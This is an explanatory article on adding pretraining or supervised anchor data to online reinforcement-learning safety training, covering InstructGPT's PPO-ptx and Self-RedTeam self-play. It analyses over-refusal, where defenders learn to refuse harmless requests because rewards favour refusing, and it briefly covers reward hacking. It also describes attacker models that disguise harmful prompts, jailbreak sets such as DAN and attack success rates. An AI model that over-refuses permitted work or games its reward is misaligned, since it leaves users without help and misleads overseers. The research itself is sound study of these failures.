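# Mixing Supervised and Pretraining Data into Online Reinforcement-Learning Safety Training

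## How online safety training works and why models drift toward refusing

Online reinforcement-learning safety training is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers prompts, many of them harmful, and a scoring program grades the answers. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes the model harder to misuse, but it may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks or cause it to refuse harmless requests. A common remedy is to also train the model on fixed text during the same stage, using ordinary documents or examples of helpful replies.

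### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the text of an enormous corpus. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. For example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To correct this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example answers and train the model to raise the probability of those answers.

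Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. In each step of the online version, the software draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes one or more responses to each. This model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. A scorer, which may be a classifier or a second language model acting as judge, gives each response a numerical reward. The software compares each reward with a baseline, often the average for other responses to the same prompt, and updates the policy to make responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The next step uses the updated policy. The training is "online" because the responses come from the current model rather than a stored file.

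These three kinds of training look quite different, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that one expression covers them all. Each update is an average, over some body of text, of

weight × ∇ log π(token | preceding text)

where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. In pretraining and SFT the weight is 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning the text is the policy's own output, and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative. Mixing is therefore easy to implement: the software computes two gradients of the same type and adds them.

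Reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser, and it can overshoot. Lambert lists policies that repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with odd characters, all while the reward looks healthy. Most implementations of training on human preferences therefore include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, π₀, which is usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The quantity to maximise becomes

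average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the difference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) identifies two purposes for the penalty, which are to preserve what the reference model knows and to limit reward hacking, where a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the scorer. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason now omit the penalty.

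### Attackers and defenders

A model trained on a fixed list of harmful prompts can learn to deflect all of them and still fail when an attacker changes tactics. Several recent systems therefore also train an attacker, a model or a role that writes difficult prompts for the defender to answer safely. In Self-RedTeam, described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both parts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models and updates them in alternation. At production scale, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, rewarded defenders both for resisting an attack and for finishing their original task, and their tests of the model that OpenAI later trained included over-refusal.

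A defender trained only against attacks can win this game by refusing everything, including harmless requests. This failure is called over-refusal. To prevent it, Self-RedTeam also gives the attacker harmless starting prompts, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious while keeping them harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues include harmless prompts in every defender batch and reward helpfulness, to prevent what they call a "degenerate refuse-everything strategy". In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), training on harmful prompts alone did produce a model that refused even harmless ones.

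### Two kinds of damage

The first kind of damage is lost general ability. The model still answers, but it reasons less well, knows less or writes worse. When alignment training causes this loss, researchers call it an alignment tax. The second kind is refusal drift, a rise in over-refusal during training. The model may be as capable as before but decline to help.

To test general ability, researchers use exam questions or have a judge compare the model's answers with another model's. To test for refusal drift, they measure benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. They prefer borderline requests, which are harmless but look harmful in wording or subject, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" XSTest, a widely used set, contains 250 such requests, written by hand.

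Loss of general ability and over-refusal can each occur with little of the other. When Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by self-play alone, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Its compliance with harmless prompts on XSTest rose slightly, from 95.6 to 97.1 percent, while compliance on a second set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell from 99.2 to 95.5 percent. In a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with AdvGame, another attacker-and-defender method, showed the reverse pattern. Its XSTest compliance dropped from 95.6 to 81.2 percent, but its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, stayed at about 90, and its knowledge and factuality scores fell by less than three points.

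A good exam score is no evidence that a model still answers borderline questions, and a high compliance rate is weak evidence that its answers are good. Refusals can also lower the exam score, because a refused question is marked wrong, and this looks like lost ability. Similarly, vague and useless replies to borderline requests can raise the compliance rate, because they still count as compliance.

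Refusals can have causes other than the training method. Some chat models of 2023 became notorious for declining to explain how to kill a Linux process, and people blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks they blamed the training method too much. The instructions that developers gave the models in deployment and the developers' guidelines for curating data also contributed. To attribute refusals to a training run, one has to compare the same model before and after it, under the same conditions.

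### Why refusing pays

A small calculation illustrates how a sensible-looking reward can favour refusal. It uses Self-RedTeam's reward rules, with both reward values set to 1 and the smaller terms left out. The defender gets +1 for a safe response and −1 for a harmful one. It gets another +1 if its decision to refuse or comply was right, and −1 if it was wrong. Let q be the share of harmless prompts, and suppose that complying with a harmful prompt always produces a harmful response.

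| Defender's behaviour | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 2q |
| Always complies | +1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 4q − 2 |
| Decides correctly every time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two averages are equal when q is two thirds, so a defender that cannot tell the prompts apart does better by refusing everything until more than two thirds of its prompts are harmless. With the even split of starting prompts that Liu and colleagues use, blanket refusal earns 1 on average and blanket compliance earns 0. The break-even point is above one half because complying with a harmful prompt loses on both reward terms, while a needless refusal loses on only one. Without the second term, a refusal would earn +1 on every prompt, and no other response could earn more.

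The same calculation applies to a single request if q is the probability that the request is harmless, given what the defender can detect. When q is 60 percent, the expected reward is 0.8 for refusing and 0.4 for complying. This pressure to refuse affects borderline requests but not clear ones, so one would expect drift to appear first in the borderline cases.

A perfect defender earns a reward of 2 whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so blanket refusal is not the best policy under this reward. But a policy that starts out poor can raise its average reward either by learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which is hard, or by simply refusing more often. A trained attacker makes the prompts harder to tell apart. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker earns reward both when a harmful prompt gets through and when the defender refuses a harmless one, so it benefits from making the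 two look alike.

Rewards are only part of the explanation, because refusal also spreads between prompts through the model's parameters. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to reject over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but rejection of harmless look-alikes also passed 20 percent. In the smallest model, the probability of refusal reached about 10 percent for a time even on normal prompts such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The account that Lu and colleagues give is that a training step on one prompt, x, changes the chance of refusing another, x′, roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two:

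change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much parameter changes that alter the model's output on one prompt also alter its output on another. K between harmful prompts and their look-alikes was high from the start and stayed high throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it refuse the look-alikes more often.

Those experiments measured supervised training, not reinforcement learning. But both methods use updates of the same form, a weight times ∇ log π, so rewarding refusals of harmful prompts should also make the model refuse harmless ones more often. Experiments are needed to measure how much including harmless prompts with their own reward offsets this effect.

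The push back against refusal can also fail. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares each response only with the others to the same prompt. If they all get the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A policy that refuses a harmless request in every sampled response may therefore get no correction from that request, because the group contains no helpful answer to reinforce. Training on a written example of a helpful answer avoids this problem because it doesn't require the policy to produce one.

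### Anchors and the KL penalty

Such examples are one kind of anchor: an extra likelihood loss on chosen text, added to reinforcement-learning updates to hold existing behaviour in place. In symbols,

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × anchor loss

where the anchor loss is the average of −log π over the chosen text, and λ, the mixing coefficient, sets its strength. One form uses pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, OpenAI's method of 2022. Another replays helpful answers, as Self-RedTeam does with answers that the model itself wrote before safety training began. In the third form, developers take separate supervised steps between the reinforcement-learning updates instead of adding the two losses together.

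An anchor and a KL penalty both keep a model near its old behaviour, but they differ mainly in the text they act on. Training software usually estimates the KL penalty by comparing log π with log π₀ on the tokens of responses the policy has just written, so the penalty acts on the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. If those prompts are all short requests for dangerous or dangerous-sounding information, the penalty doesn't directly measure changes in the model's poetry or its long conversations. An anchor acts on whatever text the developers choose, including kinds of text that never come up in safety training.

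Even on the training prompts, the penalty can be too weak to stop refusals. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the reference model refuses a certain harmless request 1 percent of the time and the policy has drifted to 50 percent. Each sampled refusal then incurs a charge of β × log 50, or about 3.9β. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, set β at 0.001, which would make the charge about 0.004, next to rewards that differ by whole points in the calculation above. (They do not rely on the penalty for this purpose. They train on harmless prompts too, to prevent a collapse into strict refusals.)

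The usual KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model by taking text the policy now generates and checking how likely the reference model was to produce it. A likelihood loss used as an anchor instead measures how likely the policy is to produce a given text, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the text consists of the original model's own answers, this loss amounts to a KL divergence in the other direction, from the old model to the new one, on prompts that the developers picked. With other text, the loss pulls the policy toward that text, whether or not the original model would have written it.

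Lambert reviews evidence that supervised training on outside text tends to disturb a model's earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does, because a model that learns from its own samples changes less. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to follow street directions and then tested it with a different set of direction words. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised training cut it to 1.3 percent. An anchor involves much less training on outside text than a full supervised run, but badly chosen text could still cause some of the forgetting that developers add it to prevent.

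## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement-learning updates

The best-known early anchor uses the model's own pretraining corpus. OpenAI introduced it with InstructGPT, a family of models made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the policy answered customers' prompts, and the researchers raised its average reward-model score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update.

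Labellers much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, but the models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public language tests. To recover the lost performance, the team added gradients from pretraining text to the PPO updates. This variant, called PPO-ptx, became the standard InstructGPT model.

### The objective

PPO-ptx training maximizes

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(z) ]

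The first average is over prompts x and the policy π's responses y. The reward model's score is r(x, y). The term with β is the KL penalty, and its reference model π₀ is the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. The second average is over passages z, drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the log-probability that the policy assigns to a passage. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and the mixing coefficient γ to 27.8. For comparison, they also trained models with γ set to zero, which they call "PPO".

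A coefficient of 27.8 looks enormous next to 0.02, but it doesn't mean that pretraining text matters 28 times as much as reward. What counts is the size of the gradient that γ multiplies. OpenAI had already fitted GPT-3 to this corpus, so near the pretrained model no small change of parameters makes the text much more probable, and the average gradient is close to zero. It grows as training moves the policy away. For small departures the anchor behaves roughly like a spring:

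pull ≈ −γ H δ

Here δ is the change in the parameters since pretraining, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss. H is large in directions where a small step makes ordinary text much less probable, and small in directions that hardly affect ordinary text. The policy can therefore still move a long way in the second kind of direction, which is how the reward can rise while the anchor is on. (The approximation holds best for a model at a minimum of its pretraining loss, and real models stop short of one.)

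The KL penalty here pulls the policy toward the supervised model on customers' prompts, and the anchor pulls it toward GPT-3 on raw documents. A policy trained with both could behave like an assistant when given an instruction and like GPT-3 otherwise, and some of the results below look very much like that.

### One update

A single round of PPO-ptx goes as follows.

1. The software draws 512 prompts, and the current policy writes a response to each.
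2. The reward model scores every finished response. The software also charges the KL penalty, token by token.
3. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The software compares this estimate with what the response earned, and the difference becomes the weight on ∇ log π.
4. The software splits the 512 episodes into eight minibatches of 64. For the first minibatch it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer. PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than 20 percent away from its value when the policy wrote the response.
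5. The software computes the gradient of log π on pretraining text, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer. With eight pretraining examples per episode, that makes about 512 examples for a minibatch of 64.
6. The optimiser changes the parameters once, using the sum. The software then repeats steps 4 to 6 for the other seven minibatches, and the next round starts with fresh responses.

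The whole run covers 256,000 episodes, so it takes about 500 rounds, 4,000 parameter updates and 2 million pretraining examples. The extra text roughly doubles the training time, but Ouyang and colleagues put the largest PPO-ptx run at only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Mixing also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, while runs with pretraining text were less sensitive to the learning rate.

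### What the pretraining text preserved

The largest losses came on reading comprehension and translation. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and the score measures how far its words overlap with a reference answer. The translation score likewise measures overlap with a reference translation. These are the results for the model with 175 billion parameters, with and without worked examples of the task in the prompt:

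| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP | no | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English | yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English | no | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

With examples in the prompt, pretraining text recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. The results were worse without examples, especially on DROP, where PPO lowered the score by more than 14 points and mixing in pretraining text restored only two. This is possibly because worked examples show that the answer should be a few words long. Without them, a policy that has learned to write replies for customers may answer in full sentences and lose points for the extra words. That would be more a change of style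 than a loss of reading ability, but the scores can't distinguish between the two.

PPO lowered scores on some tests but raised them on others. On RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, PPO raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61 to 71 percent, and PPO-ptx reached 77 percent. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, PPO scored three points below GPT-3 and PPO-ptx scored three points above it. An average over many tests would have hidden most of the declines.

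Ouyang and colleagues also mixed 10 percent pretraining text into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, for both variants, so the PPO column reflects some of it too. The gap between the last two columns therefore measures only what further mixing adds during reinforcement learning.

Adding pretraining text had little effect on labellers' preferences, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than their PPO counterparts on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

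### Which habits came back

Pretraining text contains myths, errors and abuse, and the anchor raises the probability of all of it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing may make undesirable behaviour more likely where the corpus contains it. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fit the warning. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the share of true answers was:

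| Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
| 6 billion | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175 billion | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

The smallest model lost everything it had gained from PPO. The largest lost only four points here, but when the prompt also told it to beware of myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, its share of true answers dropped from 0.944 under PPO to 0.610 under PPO-ptx.

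Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which used automatic judges. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that such judges overstated the gains of the PPO models. However, human raters did confirm the result for the smallest model, finding its PPO-ptx version slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This was the only exception to a general improvement.

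On tests of bias and toxicity, mixing in pretraining text returned the models almost exactly to their original scores. CrowS-Pairs presents two sentences that differ in the social group they mention and measures how evenly a model divides its probability between them, with 1 for a perfectly even split. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. On Winogender, a similar test about gender and occupations, the three scores were 0.735, 0.618 and 0.737. The original model therefore did better than PPO on both bias tests. In the 6-billion-parameter model, toxicity went from 0.229 to 0.214 under PPO and was 0.227 under PPO-ptx.

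None of those prompts included an instruction, so they resemble the raw documents in the anchor. PPO-ptx models of every size wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, and more toxic text when it asked for offensive text. So the anchor restored GPT-3's behavior most closely on text that looks like pretraining data, and left much of the learned instruction-following in place. This separation between prompts with and without instructions is far from clean, since truthfulness fell under an explicit instruction.

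### Why these results do not settle the question of refusals

Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers who ranked InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they left training the model to refuse for later work. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest PPO-ptx model suggested disguising the goods and bribing an employee. The team foresaw that a model trained to refuse might over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests, but they had no such model to test. The PPO-ptx results are therefore evidence about the alignment tax, but not direct evidence about refusal drift.

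Raw pretraining text may only weakly limit that drift. In Lu and colleagues' account, training on one text affects another mainly when the two are similar. If that is right, training on a random web page should do little to preserve the model's helpful answers to alarming but harmless questions.

Pretraining text might also weaken refusals indiscriminately, since polite refusals by an assistant must have been rare in GPT-3's corpus. The TruthfulQA results weakly suggest this. With the "no comment" instruction and no worked examples, about 50 percent of the largest PPO model's answers were true but uninformative, which includes answers such as "I have no comment", compared with 32 percent for PPO-ptx. These non-answers followed the prompt's instruction, so they were not over-refusals, and a model that declines fewer harmless questions may also decline fewer dangerous ones. No attack success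 rates exist for these models to show whether mixing in pretraining text makes them more or less vulnerable overall.

### Safety training without pretraining text

Anthropic's early assistant received safety training, apparently without pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement-learning updates. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) rewarded models for helpful answers and for harmless replies to people trying to provoke bad ones. They list InstructGPT's use of pretraining text as one difference from their own method. After this training, small models scored lower on an average of seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and held steady when it did.

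Bai and colleagues also ran the same procedure on models they had first fine-tuned on Python code. The larger models got better at writing short functions, even though the preference data contained almost no code. The researchers suspect that large models are less prone to forgetting.

Bai and colleagues trained no version with the pretraining mix, so their experiment can't show whether large models would benefit from it. They also note that the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the large models better than the small ones. Size alone can't explain why their results differ from OpenAI's, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost a great deal of performance.

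The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI's worst losses were in reading comprehension and translation, and Anthropic's average included neither. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found the same split within one training run of a 3-billion-parameter model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and fell later. A team that tested only common sense and stopped early would have reported an improvement.

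Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also saw a pull toward refusal. At an earlier stage of the project, their policy's harmlessness score reached the top of the range while its helpfulness lagged. They expected such a model to be "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful". They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well on harmful prompts. They partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changed the reinforcement-learning data but did not add an anchor.

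### Replay against model averaging

Lin and colleagues also put pretraining replay up against a much simpler remedy. In model averaging, developers take the parameters from before and after alignment training, θ₀ and θ, and blend them:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

In averaging, a larger α gives more weight to the new model and less to the old. Averaging needs no pretraining data and no training beyond the alignment run. Lin and colleagues compared it with replay by measuring how much ability each method retained at a given level of reward. Replay did better on reading comprehension, while averaging did better on common-sense questions and translation.

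They had picked their model, OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public, which is true of few models. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, and they replayed up to four times as much pretraining text. Their explanation for the weak showing is coverage: even the largest replay set was a tiny sample of a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, so some abilities may have been almost absent from it. By those token counts the sample was about 0.13 percent of the corpus. (Lin and colleagues themselves give 0.01 percent in one place and 0.03 percent in another.)

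Coverage can't be the full explanation. InstructGPT also used a small sample of a large corpus, yet it recovered most of the lost translation score. Its 2 million pretraining examples amount to at most about 4 billion tokens, since the model's input was limited to 2,000 tokens. The training methods also differed. For the replay test, Lin and colleagues had a model write 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and later trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the kept responses with pretraining text mixed in. This is supervised training on a fixed set of answers rather than PPO, and its result may not carry over to online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new training data as it changes.

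Other experiments in the study did use PPO, with KL penalties of different strengths, and averaging again gave the better trade-off. The PPO runs were unstable. One warning sign of collapse was that the model suddenly refused prompts or left sentences unfinished, so a jump in refusals can also mean that a run has broken down.

### Does reinforcement learning need an anchor at all?

The evidence that Lambert reviews suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs old abilities less than supervised training does. If so, the need for pretraining text may have been exaggerated. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds the same difference and looks for its cause. The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task, predicts the damage to old abilities. The algorithm itself seems not to matter, because supervised training on answers generated by a reinforcement-learning model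 gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities as reinforcement learning did.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar result and uses a toy model with bell curves to explain how reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour. Supervised training minimizes the KL divergence in the direction that spreads probability over everything in the target data, while reinforcement learning minimizes it in the direction that concentrates probability on a few good options. When the starting policy has several peaks, as a language model's presumably does, reinforcement learning can move one peak to the new task and leave the others alone. With a single peak, however, it can wipe out old behaviour faster than supervised training, as one might first expect because it concentrates probability.

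InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern well. With examples in the prompt, OpenAI's purely supervised 175-billion-parameter model scored 65.90 on SQuADv2 and 35.07 on translation, far above the PPO model's 51.95 and 26.58. The comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a different supervised model. Training for 256,000 episodes against a learned reward may also have moved the policy far from its starting point, in which case distance would still explain the lower scores. But then a strong KL penalty should have fixed the problem, and Ouyang and colleagues found that even increasing it a hundredfold did not. Most likely, the newer rule depends on what the training and the tests have in common. Web text includes some French, so its gradient directly constrains French translation at least a little, while a penalty computed on customers' prompts does not.

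### From pretraining text to example answers

Other developers soon adopted the method. Alibaba's Qwen team used pretraining gradients in the PPO stage of its 2023 chat models, as did the researchers who developed PPO-max, a more stable version of PPO from the same year. Later safety training has kept the pretraining loss term but often computes it on different text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the full structure of PPO-ptx, with a reward, a KL penalty and a weighted "PTX" loss to prevent forgetting, but computes that loss on the supervised fine-tuning dataset because the original pretraining data was unavailable. Some developers of large models now compute a PTX loss on hand-picked, high-quality samples, partly to keep the policy from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

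Replacing pretraining text with a supervised dataset barely changes the formula, but it does change the behaviour that the formula protects. Pretraining text keeps the policy close to the statistics of ordinary documents, which contain few decisions about whether to help. A supervised dataset consists of prompts and replies, so every example also trains the policy on when to comply. The anchor directly counters refusal drift if the replies answer borderline requests, but adds to it if they refuse.

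## Replaying helpful answers while attacker and defender train

Self-RedTeam adds a supervised dataset of helpful replies to training against a live attacker. Liu and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained models with and without the dataset and tested their open-ended answers, knowledge and resistance to attack. Theirs is the most direct test of adding such data, and later work such as *DACE* (2026), which also trains attacker and defender together, still uses Self-RedTeam as a baseline. However, most of the models also had to reason in private before answering, using a fixed template that seems to have caused much of the damage the supervised examples repaired.

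### The game

One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker starts from 26,000 plainly worded prompts, or seeds, taken from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker disguises half of each group by rewriting them, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. The defender's prompts therefore fall into four equal groups: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful, and disguised harmless.

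WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. These labels determine the defender's two main reward terms, one for safety and one for refusing only when it should. The attacker receives the same amounts with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues add two smaller terms. The first gives each role a fixed reward for following the reasoning template and an equal penalty for breaking it. The second rewards the attacker if its rewritten prompt gets the same label as the seed and penalizes it if the label changes.

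Whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the classifier's label for the rewritten prompt, not the seed's label. If WildGuard mistakes a disguised harmless request for a harmful one, and both main reward values are set to 1, refusing earns 2 and answering earns 0. On such prompts the reward encourages over-refusal, even though the seeds are balanced. Training on a saved example of a helpful answer raises the probability of helping, however the classifier would have labeled the prompt.

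Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the defender gave a harmful response to even one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. But refusing every prompt would never score below 0, so the defender could gain by switching to that strategy, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

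The proof uses blanket refusal as the defender's safe fallback, and a defender that refuses every request satisfies the theorem. The guarantee therefore does not prevent refusal drift. In practice, the harmless seeds, the refusal term in the reward and the supervised examples have to prevent it.

### The joint gradient step

The current policy first plays a batch of games. Each token in a response then receives the weight

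A_t = R − β × (sum of the KL charges from token t to the end)

where R is the total reward for that role. The software rescales these weights to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, separately for attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues found the separation particularly important. A likely reason is that the two roles' rewards nearly cancel. Once the defender wins most games, its rewards lie well above the joint average, and with a shared baseline the update would reinforce almost everything it writes, including careless answers.

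The algorithm, REINFORCE++, is a simplified variant of PPO with no value function. It samples one response per prompt and compares its score with the batch average. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from a harmless request that the policy always refuses, because the refusal scores below that average and the update makes it less likely. However, the update doesn't give the policy a good answer to learn from.

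The software adds the gradient from the supervised examples, which are chat replies, to the reinforcement-learning gradient before each parameter update. PPO-ptx does the same with raw documents.

The KL penalty uses the starting model as its reference, with β = 0.01. The learning rate falls from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to a tenth of that over 300 steps. With 26,000 defender responses, 13,000 attacker rewrites and 128 samples per step, the run is about one pass through the seeds. The paper says the same coefficient on the supervised loss (λ in the general formula) worked for both Llama and Qwen models, but it doesn't give the value, so readers can't use the results to choose λ.

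Because the two roles share parameters, the anchor also acts on the attacker. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that sharing parameters entangles the two objectives and may even lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues observed this with Llama 3.1. Its attacker refused to produce a rewrite in 25 percent of sampled cases, compared with about 0.1 percent or less for the three Qwen2.5 models. They attribute the refusals to Llama's own tendency to over-refuse, since the rate dropped to 7 percent in an "abliterated" Llama, a version from which a developer had removed the effect of safety training. Llama's defender therefore faced fewer real attacks than Qwen's.

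### How the model writes its own examples

The anchor dataset contains 30,000 examples. Half of the prompts are plain harmless ones from WildJailbreak, worded much like harmful requests. The other half are single-turn prompts from HelpSteer3, a public set of general requests. The starting model writes all the answers, in four steps:

1. The software draws a prompt, and the model answers it in its ordinary chat format.
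2. In a new session, the software shows the model the prompt and the finished answer and asks for the reasoning that might have led there.
3. The software joins prompt, reasoning and answer into one training example, in the format of the template.
4. A classifier removes examples with harmful content or a mistaken refusal.

The filter removed less than 3 percent, according to a 2025 draft of the paper. The abliterated Llama wrote the answers in that draft, so it is unsurprising that few were refusals.

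The model writes the reasoning for these examples after the answer, so the reasoning can't have improved the answer. The examples teach the model to open with some private reasoning and then reply as it would have without any. The starting model had never learned the template and may have behaved quite differently inside it, so this anchor doesn't simply hold the policy to its starting distribution.

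Every replayed example shows the model complying, so only the reinforcement-learning part of the update trains it to refuse harmful requests.

### What the examples restored

Self-play alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.91 to 20.99 percent. Adding SFT raised it to 38.09 percent, slightly above where it started. The model's score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about format, length or keywords, fell from 0.804 to 0.691 with self-play alone. Adding SFT raised it to 0.743, recovering a little under half of the loss. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, stayed at 0.789 throughout.

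The other models show a similar pattern on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives results for self-play without the reasoning template or the supervised examples.

| Model | Start | Self-play | Self-play + SFT | Self-play, no template, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.10 | 14.45 | 20.12 | 18.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.04 | 14.93 | 35.80 | 32.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.91 | 20.99 | 38.09 | 37.73 |
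| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.74 | 16.86 | 22.04 | 23.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 19.22 | 10.51 | 16.34 | 13.73 |

(The rows for the smallest Qwen and the abliterated Llama come from the 2025 draft, as does the last column apart from 37.73.)

The supervised examples helped every model. The two larger Qwen models recovered fully, the smallest came within a point of its starting score, and both Llamas stayed two to three points below theirs. The unmodified Llama recovered about two thirds of the points it had lost.

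Part of the damage was that answers became much shorter. The abliterated Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 2,333 characters to 582 under self-play, and SFT brought it back to 1,926. The win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers, but this correction can't restore details that a short reply leaves out. The reward only covers whether a response is safe and whether it is a refusal, so a one-line answer to a harmless request gets the same reward as a thorough one. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trained a defender from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, instead reward the amount of detail in answers to harmless prompts.

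The knowledge results are little evidence about the anchor's effect, since there was no loss for it to repair. The abliterated Llama likewise kept its scores on science, knowledge and reasoning questions without SFT, and its ARC-C accuracy was slightly higher with self-play alone (0.514) than with SFT added (0.499). In InstructGPT, by contrast, reinforcement learning without pretraining text badly damaged reading comprehension and translation. Liu and colleagues tested neither ability, so they may have missed similar damage.

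### The price in safety

Adding supervised examples also undid some of the safety gains. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, attack success on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts rose from 0.272 to 0.372 when Liu and colleagues added SFT. On DAN, a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules, it rose from 0.040 to 0.106. The starting model's rates were 0.742 and 0.217, so the model trained with SFT kept about four fifths of the improvement achieved without it on WildJailbreak and a little under two thirds on DAN.

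These are the WildJailbreak attack success rates for all five models:

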